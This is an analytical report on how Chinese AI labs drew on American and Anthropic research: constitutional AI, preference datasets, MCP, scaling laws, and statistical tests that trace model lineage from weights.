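Anthropic also held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research. It began offering Claude to customers only once the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed, by which time OpenAI had launched ChatGPT.

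Anthropic still has the 2023 statement on its website and does not appear to have announced a different policy on research. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained Anthropic's position on open-weight models in July 2026, he opposed a ban and called for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He did not discuss the publication of research.

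Anthropic's restraint about releasing products has weakened more visibly. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's complaint that the company's leaders gave investors and staff the impression they would release only "second-best" models. The critic says Anthropic later released models that advanced the frontier, such as Claude 3 Opus, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. A better public model gives competitors more to study, even if the research behind it stays private.

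### How constitutional AI works

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, is the training method that Chinese labs most clearly took from the company. In ordinary RLHF, people compare answers for harmfulness as well as usefulness. The workers who did this for Anthropic tended to reward evasive answers, so its earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced the human judgements about harm with those of a language model applying 16 written principles.

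The first stage starts with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model answers by recommending an app. The software prompts the model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and the model replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The software then prompts it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the idea. Anthropic repeated this cycle four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, picking a principle at random each time to guide the critique and rewrite. It then fine-tuned a base model on all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

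The critiques mattered little for large models, which improved about as much when they rewrote their answers without critiquing them first. Some critiques were also inaccurate or exaggerated. Anthropic kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to each prompt. A feedback model reads them together with a principle and chooses the less harmful one. One principle tells it to pick the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Anthropic records how likely the feedback model was to choose each answer. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.06 and "B" 0.02, these scale up to 0.75 and 0.25. The reward model then learns to score answers by reducing the loss

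loss = −p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores and p is the share for A, in this case 0.75. This is InstructGPT's loss with an uncertain label. It is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) equals p, which happens at a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1. If the label were "A is better", a wider gap would always reduce the loss, and the reward model would become overconfident. Anthropic got much better results with the uncertain labels.

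Anthropic also let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This pushed p close to 0 or 1 for almost every choice, so Anthropic limited p to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the ideal gap to at most 0.41. Without a limit, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

The rest of the method is ordinary RLHF. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these machine-made comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still decided what counted as helpful. The resulting models were less harmful than similarly helpful models trained on human labels, and they were almost never evasive. Overtrained models, though, became preachy or told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

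### What DeepSeek kept and changed

DeepSeek used the method in December 2024 for a broader purpose, to score essays, advice and other answers that a program can't check. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls this "the constitutional AI approach" and says V3's own votes served as feedback. DeepSeek kept the central idea of having a language model judge answers using written guidance. But the report lists no principles and doesn't mention the stage in which a model criticises and rewrites its answers.

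DeepSeek tested V3 as a judge on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. V3 averaged 87.0% with a single judgement and 89.6% with a majority vote of six judgements. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.7% with a single judgement. On the difficult chat questions, voting raised V3's accuracy only from 79.8% to 82.6%. If V3 had the same chance of error on every question and its mistakes were independent, six votes would have raised it to about 94%. V3 evidently repeats many of its mistakes from one vote to the next, so voting can't remove them.

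DeepSeek says that constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published to make models harmless, significantly improved V3 in "subjective evaluations", which rely on a judge's opinion of the answers. But DeepSeek gives no figures comparing V3 with and without the method. V3 scored 70.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, and its predecessor scored 50.5%, but V3 also had a new base model and training data from DeepSeek's reasoning models. DeepSeek also doesn't report whether the method made V3 safer.

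In April 2025, researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua changed the method further in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025). They credited constitutional AI with introducing principles for language models, but had the judge write its own principles for each question. They first tested whether principles help. On difficult chat questions, Google's Gemma-2-27B chose correctly 59.1% of the time with no principles, 64.0% with principles it had written and 68.0% with a filtered set written by GPT-4o. The filter kept principles that had led GPT-4o to the known right answer, which a judge in real use wouldn't have, so the 68.0% figure overstates the method's benefit.

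The researchers therefore trained Gemma to write better principles. For each question, it wrote principles, used them to criticise the answers, and scored each answer from 1 to 10. It earned a reward of 1 if the best answer got the highest score and −1 if not, and GRPO used these rewards to update the model. Once trained, the judge writes principles and scores the answers several times, then adds up the scores. If two answers both get 7 the first time, then 8 and 6 the second time, the totals of 15 and 13 break the tie. Repeating the process up to 32 times improved the judge more than using a larger model did.

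| | Anthropic, 2022 | DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | DeepSeek and Tsinghua, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge assesses | Harmfulness | Open-ended answers in general | Answers of any kind |
| Principles | 16, written by researchers and published | Not published | Written by the judge for each question |
| Judge | A separate feedback model | DeepSeek-V3 | A trained version of Gemma-2-27B |
| How it combines judgements | A random principle for each comparison | Voting | Adding up scores, with an optional filter for bad judgements |

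DeepSeek's 2025 method needs a dataset that already records which answer is better, so it brings back some of the labelling that Anthropic had tried to avoid. Moonshot also trained its July 2025 model, Kimi K2, partly by having it judge its own answers against written criteria.

### Principles and preference data

In 2023, before fine-tuning Baichuan 2, Baichuan took a simpler idea from Anthropic and had people label prompts as helpful or harmless according to "key principles similar to Claude". This was not constitutional AI, because people did the labelling. Baichuan did not publish its list of principles.

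Anthropic had also released the human comparisons from its earlier RLHF work as the HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset. The clearest example of Chinese researchers training on it is the study of RLHF by Fudan University and ByteDance. Zheng and colleagues trained their English reward model on 160,000 of Anthropic's pairs, 118,000 about helpfulness and 42,000 about harmlessness. They followed earlier Anthropic work in training the model to predict the text of the better answer as well as score it.

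The group paid professional annotators to label 39,000 new pairs for its Chinese reward model, whose choices matched people's more often than the English model's did. The answers in many of Anthropic's pairs were close in quality, which made it hard to pick the better one. The English model also gave lower scores to answers that admitted ignorance. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi date pastry, it scored an answer that confidently called the dish a porridge above one that asked for more information.

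Alibaba used Anthropic's data at least for testing. Bai and colleagues report that after training on a large, rough set of comparisons, Qwen's reward model picked the preferred answer in 76.5% of one group of Anthropic's pairs, compared with 62.7% of Alibaba's own. Alibaba doesn't identify the rough set, but it calls the test data "out-of-distribution", which suggests that the set didn't include Anthropic's training pairs. Fine-tuning on Alibaba's own comparisons then lowered the score on Anthropic's pairs to 74.0%.

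Chinese researchers soon had public preference data of their own. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) selected four datasets that researchers often used, including one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, PKU-SafeRLHF.

### The Model Context Protocol and services that imitate Claude's

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting models to tools such as calendars, databases and web browsers. Each tool's server lists the actions it offers, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The chat program shows this list to the model. When the model writes a request in the right format, the program sends it to the server and adds the reply to the conversation. Connecting 10 chat programs to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate connectors without a common standard, but with MCP it takes 110, one for each program and each tool.

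Moonshot used these tools as training material for Kimi K2. According to *How Kimi K2 Became One of the Best Tool-Using Models* (2025), it gathered more than 3,000 MCP tools from the code-sharing site GitHub, filtered out those with poor descriptions, and invented many of its own. Moonshot then created hundreds of simulated agents with different sets of tools and had them carry out tasks for simulated users, while a language model graded their work. Anthropic contributed the common format, but developers from many organisations wrote the tools gathered from GitHub.

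Chinese models could use tools before MCP existed. In 2023 Alibaba trained Qwen with ReAct, an American method in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling a tool. About 2,000 of Qwen's training examples were for tool use and similar agent work. On Alibaba's own test, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen chose the right tool 98% of the time from up to five it hadn't seen in training, compared with 95% for GPT-4. MCP's main contribution was therefore a large supply of tools in one format.

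Anthropic published another format, agent skills, in late 2025. A skill is a folder of instructions and small programs that a model opens only when a task needs it, so the instructions don't fill its context the rest of the time. Alibaba's Qwen Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code both support skills. Skills are for using a model and contain nothing about how Anthropic trains Claude.

Since mid-2025 DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have also accepted requests written for Claude's programming interface. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, can change the server address and access key to use a Chinese model instead. This mainly helps the Chinese companies win customers, because developers can switch without learning a new program. It may also help with training, because Claude Code sends Anthropic's instructions and tool descriptions along with the user's request, so the Chinese company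 can see the conditions its model has to work under.

### Did Anthropic's restraint matter?

Chinese technical reports credit Anthropic with alignment methods and data, but Anthropic supplied none of the standard parts of a 2023-style model and none of the scaling laws that Chinese labs used to plan their training. This record is consistent with a successful policy of secrecy, but citations can't show whether Chinese labs never found a method that Anthropic kept secret or worked it out for themselves.

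Other researchers published similar work on alignment. *QA-LIGN* (2025) lists several examples, including a 2022 paper from DeepMind on chatbots that follow rules, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and a 2024 method from OpenAI that rewards a model for following safety rules. DeepMind's paper came out three months before *Constitutional AI*, and the other two came later. Anthropic acknowledged that DeepMind had designed its rules more carefully. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) notes that some later methods, including Dromedary, built directly on Anthropic's. This suggests that Anthropic's alignment ideas spread easily once it published them, and that some of its unpublished work would have spread too.

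Anthropic's secrecy about its methods probably mattered more from 2023 than in 2022. In 2022 OpenAI and DeepMind were still publishing detailed methods, so other labs lost little from what Anthropic kept private. Its decision not to release Claude that spring may have delayed the public demonstration of a capable chatbot by about half a year, until ChatGPT appeared. From 2023 the other leading American labs published much less, so a detailed Anthropic paper on, for example, training coding agents could have saved Chinese labs a lot of work.

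But by then Claude was on sale, and competitors could learn from its behaviour. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, though not level with them. If he is right, keeping research private can't preserve a long lead while competitors can use the product.

### The scaling papers by Anthropic's founders

Chinese labs probably gained more from the work Anthropic's founders did before starting the company than from their work since. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei all worked on OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law papers, whose formulas Baichuan and Tencent later used to plan their models. Brown and Amodei also co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, which Alibaba cited as a basis for its RLHF.

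These papers belong to OpenAI in a count by lab, but the researchers' motives matter more in a count of what people worried about AI safety contributed. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that one reason for the scaling research was to move towards AI systems that could read and write, because researchers could more easily use them for experiments involving human values. That is the founders' own account, written three years later, but it fits their decision to leave OpenAI and start a lab with safety as its stated purpose. So even someone who doubts OpenAI's motives as a company has some reason to count these papers as the work of safety-motivated researchers.

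## How can a model's origins be measured?

01.AI almost certainly trained Yi-34B's weights itself, but its technical report names more than 30 outside methods, tools and datasets. Counting only models built on American weights would therefore leave out Yi, despite the large American contribution to the model. Researchers and journalists have tried to measure borrowing with download records, conference papers and tests on model weights. Anyone can also count the outside work that labs list in their reports.

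### Declared parents and downloads

A developer who uploads a model to Hugging Face can state which model it came from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is optional and that nobody checks it.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, combined information about models' parents with Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of them work at Hugging Face and could use logs that the public can't see. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads. This removed over half the models on the site but only 2.4% of downloads. For the most popular models, they paid annotators to record the parent, because the site's records often lack it.

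Automated software also keeps downloading old models when nobody is using them. vLLM's testing system, for example, regularly downloads a small Meta model from 2022. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

| Who uploaded the model | Share of downloads, 2020 to 2025 | Share for models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
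| US organisations | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| Chinese organisations | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| Users with no organisation | 38.7% | 33.8% |

By this measure, China has overtaken the United States, but by only 1.3 percentage points. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team account for about 14 of China's 17 points. More than half of the recent downloads were of models not assigned to any country. The biggest uploader was an online group called lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads, nearly as much as all of China. It mainly repackages other developers' models so they run on ordinary computers. When someone downloads its copy of a Qwen model, the download counts toward the group's share, not Alibaba's.

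For some of their charts, Longpre and colleagues instead gave the credit to the developer of the base model. The choice matters a lot for the Chinese models of 2023. If people download Chinese Alpaca 1,000 times, the first rule credits the Chinese team that uploaded it and the second credits Meta. The second rule also gives Meta all the credit for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, even though DeepSeek supplied the 800,000 examples that taught the model to reason. Neither rule gives Meta any credit for Yi-34B, because a model that only copies another's design isn't counted as derived from it.

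Download counts are also a poor guide to the largest models. Half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with 406 million weights or fewer, about a hundredth the size of Yi-34B. Totals from different sources are hard to compare. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that Qwen had passed 700 million downloads by January, which would be almost a third of the 2.2 billion Longpre and colleagues counted for all models over five years. The Qwen figure probably comes from the hosting site's public counters, which filter out fewer repeat and automatic downloads.

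### What 5,290 conference papers mention

WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, published in January 2026, instead analysed all 5,290 research papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the field's best-known conference. Reporter Will Knight used OpenAI's coding model Codex to write programs that identified American and Chinese institutions in the author lists and searched the papers. He then checked as many of the results by hand as he could.

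The Transformer featured in 292 papers with authors from Chinese institutions, and Meta's Llama was a key element in 106. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 papers with authors from American organisations. Researchers from the two countries co-wrote 141 of the papers, or roughly 3%, about the same share as in 2024.

The count of 292 must be far below the number of Chinese papers that depend on the Transformer. KrASIA reports that Chinese institutions were among the conference's largest sources of papers, with Tsinghua University the largest of all, and nearly every language model is a Transformer. The search probably found only the papers that discuss the design explicitly. Researchers rarely mention a method once everybody uses it, so this kind of count is least reliable for the most widely borrowed methods.

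The figures 106 and 63 also don't show that Chinese researchers rely on American models more than the reverse. WIRED doesn't say how many papers had Chinese or American authors in total, so nobody can turn the two numbers into rates. Nor does it say how often Chinese researchers used Qwen. And a "key element" of a paper may have no connection with any product. For example, a student in Beijing might test a new compression method on Llama because reviewers know the model well, without anything of Meta's ending up in a Chinese chatbot.

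### How the permutation test works

Weights give much stronger evidence of descent. The feed-forward block in each layer of a Transformer calculates thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units. LLaMA-7B has 11,008 of them per layer. The order of the units is arbitrary, so swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, doesn't change the model's answers.

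Two labs that start from different random numbers have no reason to end up with similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning, however, adjusts the weights and leaves each unit where it was. The basic test by Zhu and colleagues at Stanford relies on this difference:

1. Measure how similar the weights of models A and B are, comparing each position in A with the same position in B.
2. Shuffle A's units at random, moving their weights with them, and measure the similarity again.
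3. Repeat this until there are 99 shuffled versions of A.
4. Rank the original against the shuffled versions.

If the models are independent, A's original order is one more random order, so it has a 1% chance of ranking first out of 100. Ranking first therefore gives a p-value of 0.01. The calculation doesn't depend on what text either lab used.

To get smaller p-values this way, a tester needs more shuffles and more computation, so Zhu and colleagues also designed a faster version. It pairs each unit in A with one in B so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then checks whether the partners have the same position numbers. With h units, and d the difference in position between two partners, the score is

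r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Suppose there are five units. If units 1 to 5 in A pair with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 in B, the sum of d² is 2 and r is 0.9. If they pair with 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3, the sum is 22 and r is −0.1. Five units are too few to prove much, but with 11,008 units even a weak tendency to pair in order is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test then combines the p-values from all 32 layers.

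Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with LLaMA-7B's architecture and publicly known histories. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. The hardest case was probably Llemma, a mathematics model trained from Llama 2, through Code Llama, on 750 billion more tokens. In a separate comparison of larger models, the test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2-70B.

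Comparing models' outputs is much less reliable than comparing their weights. Llama 2's predictions are closer to the first LLaMA's than to Code Llama's, even though Code Llama was built from Llama 2's weights and the first LLaMA's weights are unrelated. Because the weights of the first LLaMA and Llama 2 are unrelated, Meta must have trained Llama 2 from new random weights. A Chinese model that shows no relation to Llama 2 could therefore still contain weights from the first LLaMA, so investigators have to test it against both.

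False alarms don't seem to be a problem. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design and dataset but different random starting weights, and after 18 billion tokens the tests still found no clear sign of a relationship. Good evidence that two models are independent therefore doesn't show that their labs used different data or designs.

### How a copier could hide, and what distillation leaves behind

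A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could fine-tune it and then shuffle its hidden units. The model would work as before, but the basic test would fail. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for this case. In a SwiGLU block, each hidden unit has one set of incoming weights for its value and another for the gate that controls it. The test pairs up the units of two models by their gates, then again by their values. Shuffling moves both sets of weights together, so the two pairings still agree if the models are related.

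This version also works on models of different shapes. Zhu and colleagues replaced a feed-forward block in Vicuna with one twice as wide and trained the new block from scratch. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the test still found the link between Vicuna and Llama 2. The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 unrelated pairs its output behaved as a p-value should.

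Neither test detects distillation. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if one then learned from the other's answers. The Llama versions of DeepSeek's small R1 models, for example, would count as related to Llama and independent of R1, even though R1's answers made them good at mathematics. So a weight test can't help assess the American accusations of 2026, which were about outputs.

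### Did Huawei copy Qwen?

In July 2025, a dispute involving two Chinese companies showed how a weak test of a model's weights can mislead. Huawei had just released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on its own Ascend chips. Days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed in a paper that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

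HonestAGI used the standard deviation to measure how widely the attention weights in each layer were spread. It then compared how this spread changed from the first layer to the last in Pangu and Qwen. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied training Pangu from another company's model. It said it had used some open-source code and followed the licences. A Pangu developer replied that the same method gave correlations above 0.8 for other pairs of models, including Baichuan 2 and Qwen, which nobody suspects of sharing weights.

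That reply seriously weakens the accusation. HonestAGI reduced billions of weights to a few dozen numbers for each type of matrix, one per layer. If the spread of the weights tends to change with depth in the same way in most Transformers, unrelated models will also have a high correlation. To interpret the correlation of 0.927, HonestAGI needed to know how often independent models score that high, which the Stanford test determines by shuffling. An anonymous writer who claimed to work at Huawei then alleged that one of its teams had repackaged Qwen models, but outsiders could not check this.

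The correlation doesn't rule out copying by Huawei either, since a copied model would also score high. The second Stanford test would be a better way to check because it can compare models with different architectures, and both companies have published their weights.

### Which model came first?

Most tests of relatedness give the same result when the two models are swapped, so they can't show which model was derived from the other. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family.

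If each model were a point on a map, a parent might be at (0, 0) and its two fine-tuned children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two children are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. The directions from the first child to the parent and to the other child are only 45 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.71. Real models have billions of coordinates, but different fine-tuning runs still tend to move the weights in directions that are nearly at right angles. If either of two models could be the parent, the one that gives the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent.

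Li and colleagues tested this on 176 language models from 16 families and got 95.3% of the parent-child decisions right. They judged correctness by what developers had declared on Hugging Face, so the accuracy figure depends on those declarations being true. The method can fail if the child has changed much less than the third model. For example, if the child's change is 0.3 times as large and the cosine between the two changes is 0.2, the parent scores 0.2 and the child about 0.1, so the rule picks the child as the parent. The tester also has to know beforehand that the models belong to one family.

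Ogawa and colleagues reconstruct models' family trees without the weights, using the probabilities that models assign to given answers. If a developer fine-tunes a model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on law, the first fine-tuned model should assign higher probabilities to the mathematics examples than the base model does, and the second should assign higher probabilities to both the mathematics and the law examples. The researchers infer the order of the models from which gains each has inherited.

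The researchers built 25 small family trees of models from three base models and seven tasks. When given the actual fine-tuning examples, their method identified a model's parent correctly 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven models. But the method assumes that the tester knows all the tasks and has every model in the tree. An investigator studying a Chinese lab's flagship model would rarely have that information or all those models.

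### Counting the ingredients in Yi and Baichuan 2

Technical reports cover the methods and software that tests of a model's weights miss. *Yi* and the Baichuan 2 report by Yang and colleagues are detailed enough to tally these. The tally below counts each outside method, tool or dataset that a company says it used, followed or adapted, and assigns it to the institution where its main authors worked. It covers the text versions of Yi-6B and Yi-34B, and for Baichuan 2 the main training run and the principal alignment methods. It leaves out test questions, number formats, general programming tools, and older ideas behind a listed method.

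| Supplier | Yi | Baichuan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | **1:** ChatML | **3:** scaling formula, InstructGPT's reward-model loss, PPO |
| DeepMind | **3:** filters for repetitive text, Chinchilla as a guide to size, research on types of harmful answer | **0** |
| Anthropic | **0** | **1:** labelling principles similar to Claude's |
| Google | **5:** Transformer, SwiGLU, grouped-query attention, tokenizer software, a pattern for worked solutions | **5:** Transformer, SwiGLU, tokenizer software, memory-saving attention, a penalty on very large output scores |
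| Meta | **4:** LLaMA's code, slower rotary embeddings, tools for sorting web pages, a style for answers | **1:** xFormers |
| Other companies | **7:** rotary embeddings, ZeRO, Megatron, 4-bit compression, a way to write harder instructions, two methods of balancing fine-tuning data | **3:** rotary embeddings, ZeRO, Nvidia's method of splitting layers |
| Universities and nonprofits | **17:** Common Crawl's web archive, text-scoring software, a way to set filter thresholds, removal of duplicates, byte-pair encoding, AdamW, NEFTune, a dataset on harmful answers, FlashAttention, PagedAttention, dynamic batching, three more compression methods, a way to split long texts across chips, two methods of preparing long texts | **8:** byte-pair encoding, AdamW, RMSNorm, pre-normalisation, ALiBi position method, a way to stabilise softmax, memory-saving tensor splitting, DPO |
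| **Total** | **37** | **21** |

Google, Meta, other companies, universities and nonprofits supplied 33 of Yi's 37 ingredients. OpenAI supplied three of Baichuan 2's 21 ingredients but only one of Yi's, mainly because Baichuan used RLHF while 01.AI relied on supervised fine-tuning for its chat model. 01.AI built software that could run PPO and DPO, but counting those two methods would add only one ingredient from OpenAI and one from Stanford.

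Some of the suppliers weren't American. Rotary embeddings came from China, and Alibaba developed both methods used to balance Yi's fine-tuning data. A state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi, which the table groups with the nonprofits, developed the procedure for removing duplicates. Including Yi's image models would further increase the share from nonprofits and universities, because 01.AI trained them with LAION's encoder and many public image collections.

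An equal count gives one point each to the Transformer and NEFTune, a University of Maryland technique that adds random noise to the token vectors during fine-tuning. 01.AI used NEFTune for 300 training steps, and its chatbot would probably have been only slightly worse without it, but the company would have needed a different kind of model without the Transformer. The next table shows how the shares change when some ingredients get ten points instead of one, or when DeepMind counts as part of Google.

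| How the ingredients count | Yi: safety-motivated labs | Yi: Google | Baichuan 2: safety-motivated labs | Baichuan 2: Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 11% | 14% | 19% | 24% |
| Equally, with DeepMind moved to Google | 3% | 22% | 19% | 24% |
| Transformer gets ten points | 9% | 30% | 13% | 47% |
| Transformer, reward-model loss and PPO get ten points each | 9% | 30% | 46% | 29% |

If DeepMind is not counted as a safety-motivated lab, Yi loses three of its four ingredients from such labs, while Baichuan 2's count stays the same. Yi's pattern for worked solutions came from the merged Google DeepMind, so it could arguably be added to the safety-motivated count. The results depend even more on how much each ingredient counts. A reader who thinks RLHF is what made chatbots useful can give it ten points and every other ingredient one, and get a safety-motivated share of 46% for Baichuan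 2. A reader who thinks only the Transformer was essential can give it the ten points instead and get 13%. Ten points is an arbitrary choice, as is giving every ingredient one point.

The result also depends on what counts as a single contribution. Yi's compression methods count four times because they come from four papers, while 01.AI's use of LLaMA's code counts once, though it probably saved far more work.

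Companies also choose what to cite, sometimes after the fact. 01.AI says that its preparation of long texts mostly follows two earlier papers, but elsewhere it calls one of them, from February 2024, "concurrent work". If the work was concurrent, 01.AI may have developed much of the method itself. Training data are even harder to trace. Longpre and colleagues found that models with openly available training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

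Some borrowing doesn't appear in the reports. Yang and colleagues describe Baichuan 2's architecture as a modified Transformer and don't list LLaMA among its sources. Yet the 7-billion-weight version has the same dimensions as LLaMA-7B apart from its vocabulary size, and Baichuan had openly followed LLaMA's design in its first model. Counting that design would raise Meta's contribution to Baichuan 2 from one ingredient to two.

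## Would Chinese labs have found the same methods elsewhere?

Chinese labs would probably have found most of the same methods elsewhere within a few months. If OpenAI publishes a method in March and a university would have published an equally good one in June, OpenAI has saved its competitors three months, even if every later chatbot relies on the method. If the competitors don't start using it until the following year, OpenAI has saved them no time. A tally of suppliers, like the one for Yi and Baichuan 2, therefore can't show how much difference each supplier made.

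The replacement also has to be independent of the original. Some alternatives to RLHF were new versions of it, and nobody could have developed them if RLHF hadn't existed.

### What could have replaced RLHF?

Google had published two other ways to make language models more useful before OpenAI's RLHF paper of March 2022. The first was instruction tuning, which Google used for a model called FLAN in September 2021. Google took dozens of existing datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, rewrote them as instructions with answers, and fine-tuned a model on them. This didn't depend on RLHF, but many of the answers were only a word or a sentence long, which made them poor training data for a chatbot. In OpenAI's own tests, contractors preferred InstructGPT about 78% of the time to a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN's data.

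Google's chatbot LaMDA, which it described in January 2022, was a closer substitute. Google paid people to rate replies for qualities such as good sense and safety, and trained LaMDA to predict the ratings. LaMDA then wrote several replies to each message and sent the one with the best predicted ratings. These predictions were much like the scores from OpenAI's reward model, which OpenAI used to change its model's weights. Choosing between replies takes more computation for every answer, but avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

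Anthropic published its own account of RLHF in April 2022, a month after OpenAI. It would have been a very good substitute for OpenAI's paper, but Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened without safety-motivated labs.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, a paper mainly from Meta, tried to do without reinforcement learning altogether. In May 2023 they fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight LLaMA on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the rest themselves. People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots:

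| Compared with | LIMA's answer was better or about as good |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, but LIMA also beat a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on Stanford's 52,000 Alpaca examples. The team concluded that a model learns almost everything it knows before fine-tuning, which mostly teaches it a style. LIMA was less reliable on safety. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have made companies responsible for what their public chatbots write, so a company there would have needed a safer model.

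LIMA's method didn't need RLHF, but it still relied on earlier work. It used Meta's weights, and its training data included answers written in the style of a helpful AI assistant, six months after ChatGPT had made that style widely known.

DPO came out in the same month as LIMA, but it is derived from RLHF's formulas, so it isn't an independent substitute. Rafailov and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 6 billion weights. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, November 2023) was the first paper to show DPO working stably on a model with 70 billion weights. DPO raised that model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges open-ended answers, from 86.6% to 95.1%. The model's average over seven tests fell slightly, mostly because it got worse at answering questions in languages other than English.

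The 86.6% came from supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, but the training data depended partly on RLHF. Nearly two thirds of the examples came from datasets that OpenAI's models had written at least in part, and OpenAI had trained those models with RLHF. Chinese Alpaca and many other models of 2023 were also trained on ChatGPT's answers, so their developers benefited from RLHF without doing it themselves.

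### Yi-Chat as a test

01.AI's chat model is the best evidence that a Chinese lab could manage without RLHF. The company's engineers prepared fewer than 10,000 conversations, checked every one by hand, and trained the model to predict the responses token by token. Training ran for 300 steps of 64 conversations each, or about two passes through the data. In early experiments, this small set had worked better than public datasets with several hundred thousand examples.

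*Yi* gives the model's rating in December 2023 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. The ratings work like those in chess, so a model rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Expected wins for Yi-34B-Chat (rated 1110) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1243 | 32% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1117 | 49% |
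| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 1077 | 55% |

Users liked Yi-Chat almost exactly as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo and slightly more than Llama 2-Chat, which has twice as many weights and was trained with RLHF.

Yi also had a better base model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. In 01.AI's table, Yi scored 76.3% on MMLU, compared with 69.7% for Llama 2-70B and 69.1% for GPT-3.5. 01.AI didn't report a comparison of Yi-Chat with and without RLHF. Zhipu did make that comparison with its own model, and the RLHF version won twice as often as it lost. RLHF probably would have improved Yi-Chat too, but 01.AI had a competitive product without it.

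01.AI also revised its examples over several rounds of user feedback, so human preferences still shaped the model, but through the engineers' editing instead of a reward model. By the time 01.AI released Yi-Chat, its engineers had been able to study ChatGPT for a year. Yi-Chat is therefore good evidence that Chinese labs didn't need OpenAI's algorithm, but much weaker evidence that they would have built chatbots so soon if OpenAI hadn't built one first.

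Reasoning models are a harder case, because DeepSeek did use reinforcement learning for R1, with an algorithm, GRPO, that modifies OpenAI's PPO. But the basic method of making successful answers more likely is much older than PPO. The American researcher Ronald Williams published an algorithm for it, REINFORCE, in 1992. DeepSeek might have built something like GRPO from REINFORCE instead, though there is no evidence of how long that would have taken.

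### Who else had scaling laws?

The Chinese company Baidu published scaling laws two years before OpenAI. In December 2017, researchers at its Silicon Valley laboratory showed that in translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image recognition, error falls as a power law as the training data grow. In September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper, a group led from MIT fitted a formula for error with one term for model size, one for data and a constant, the same form as DeepMind's 2022 formula.

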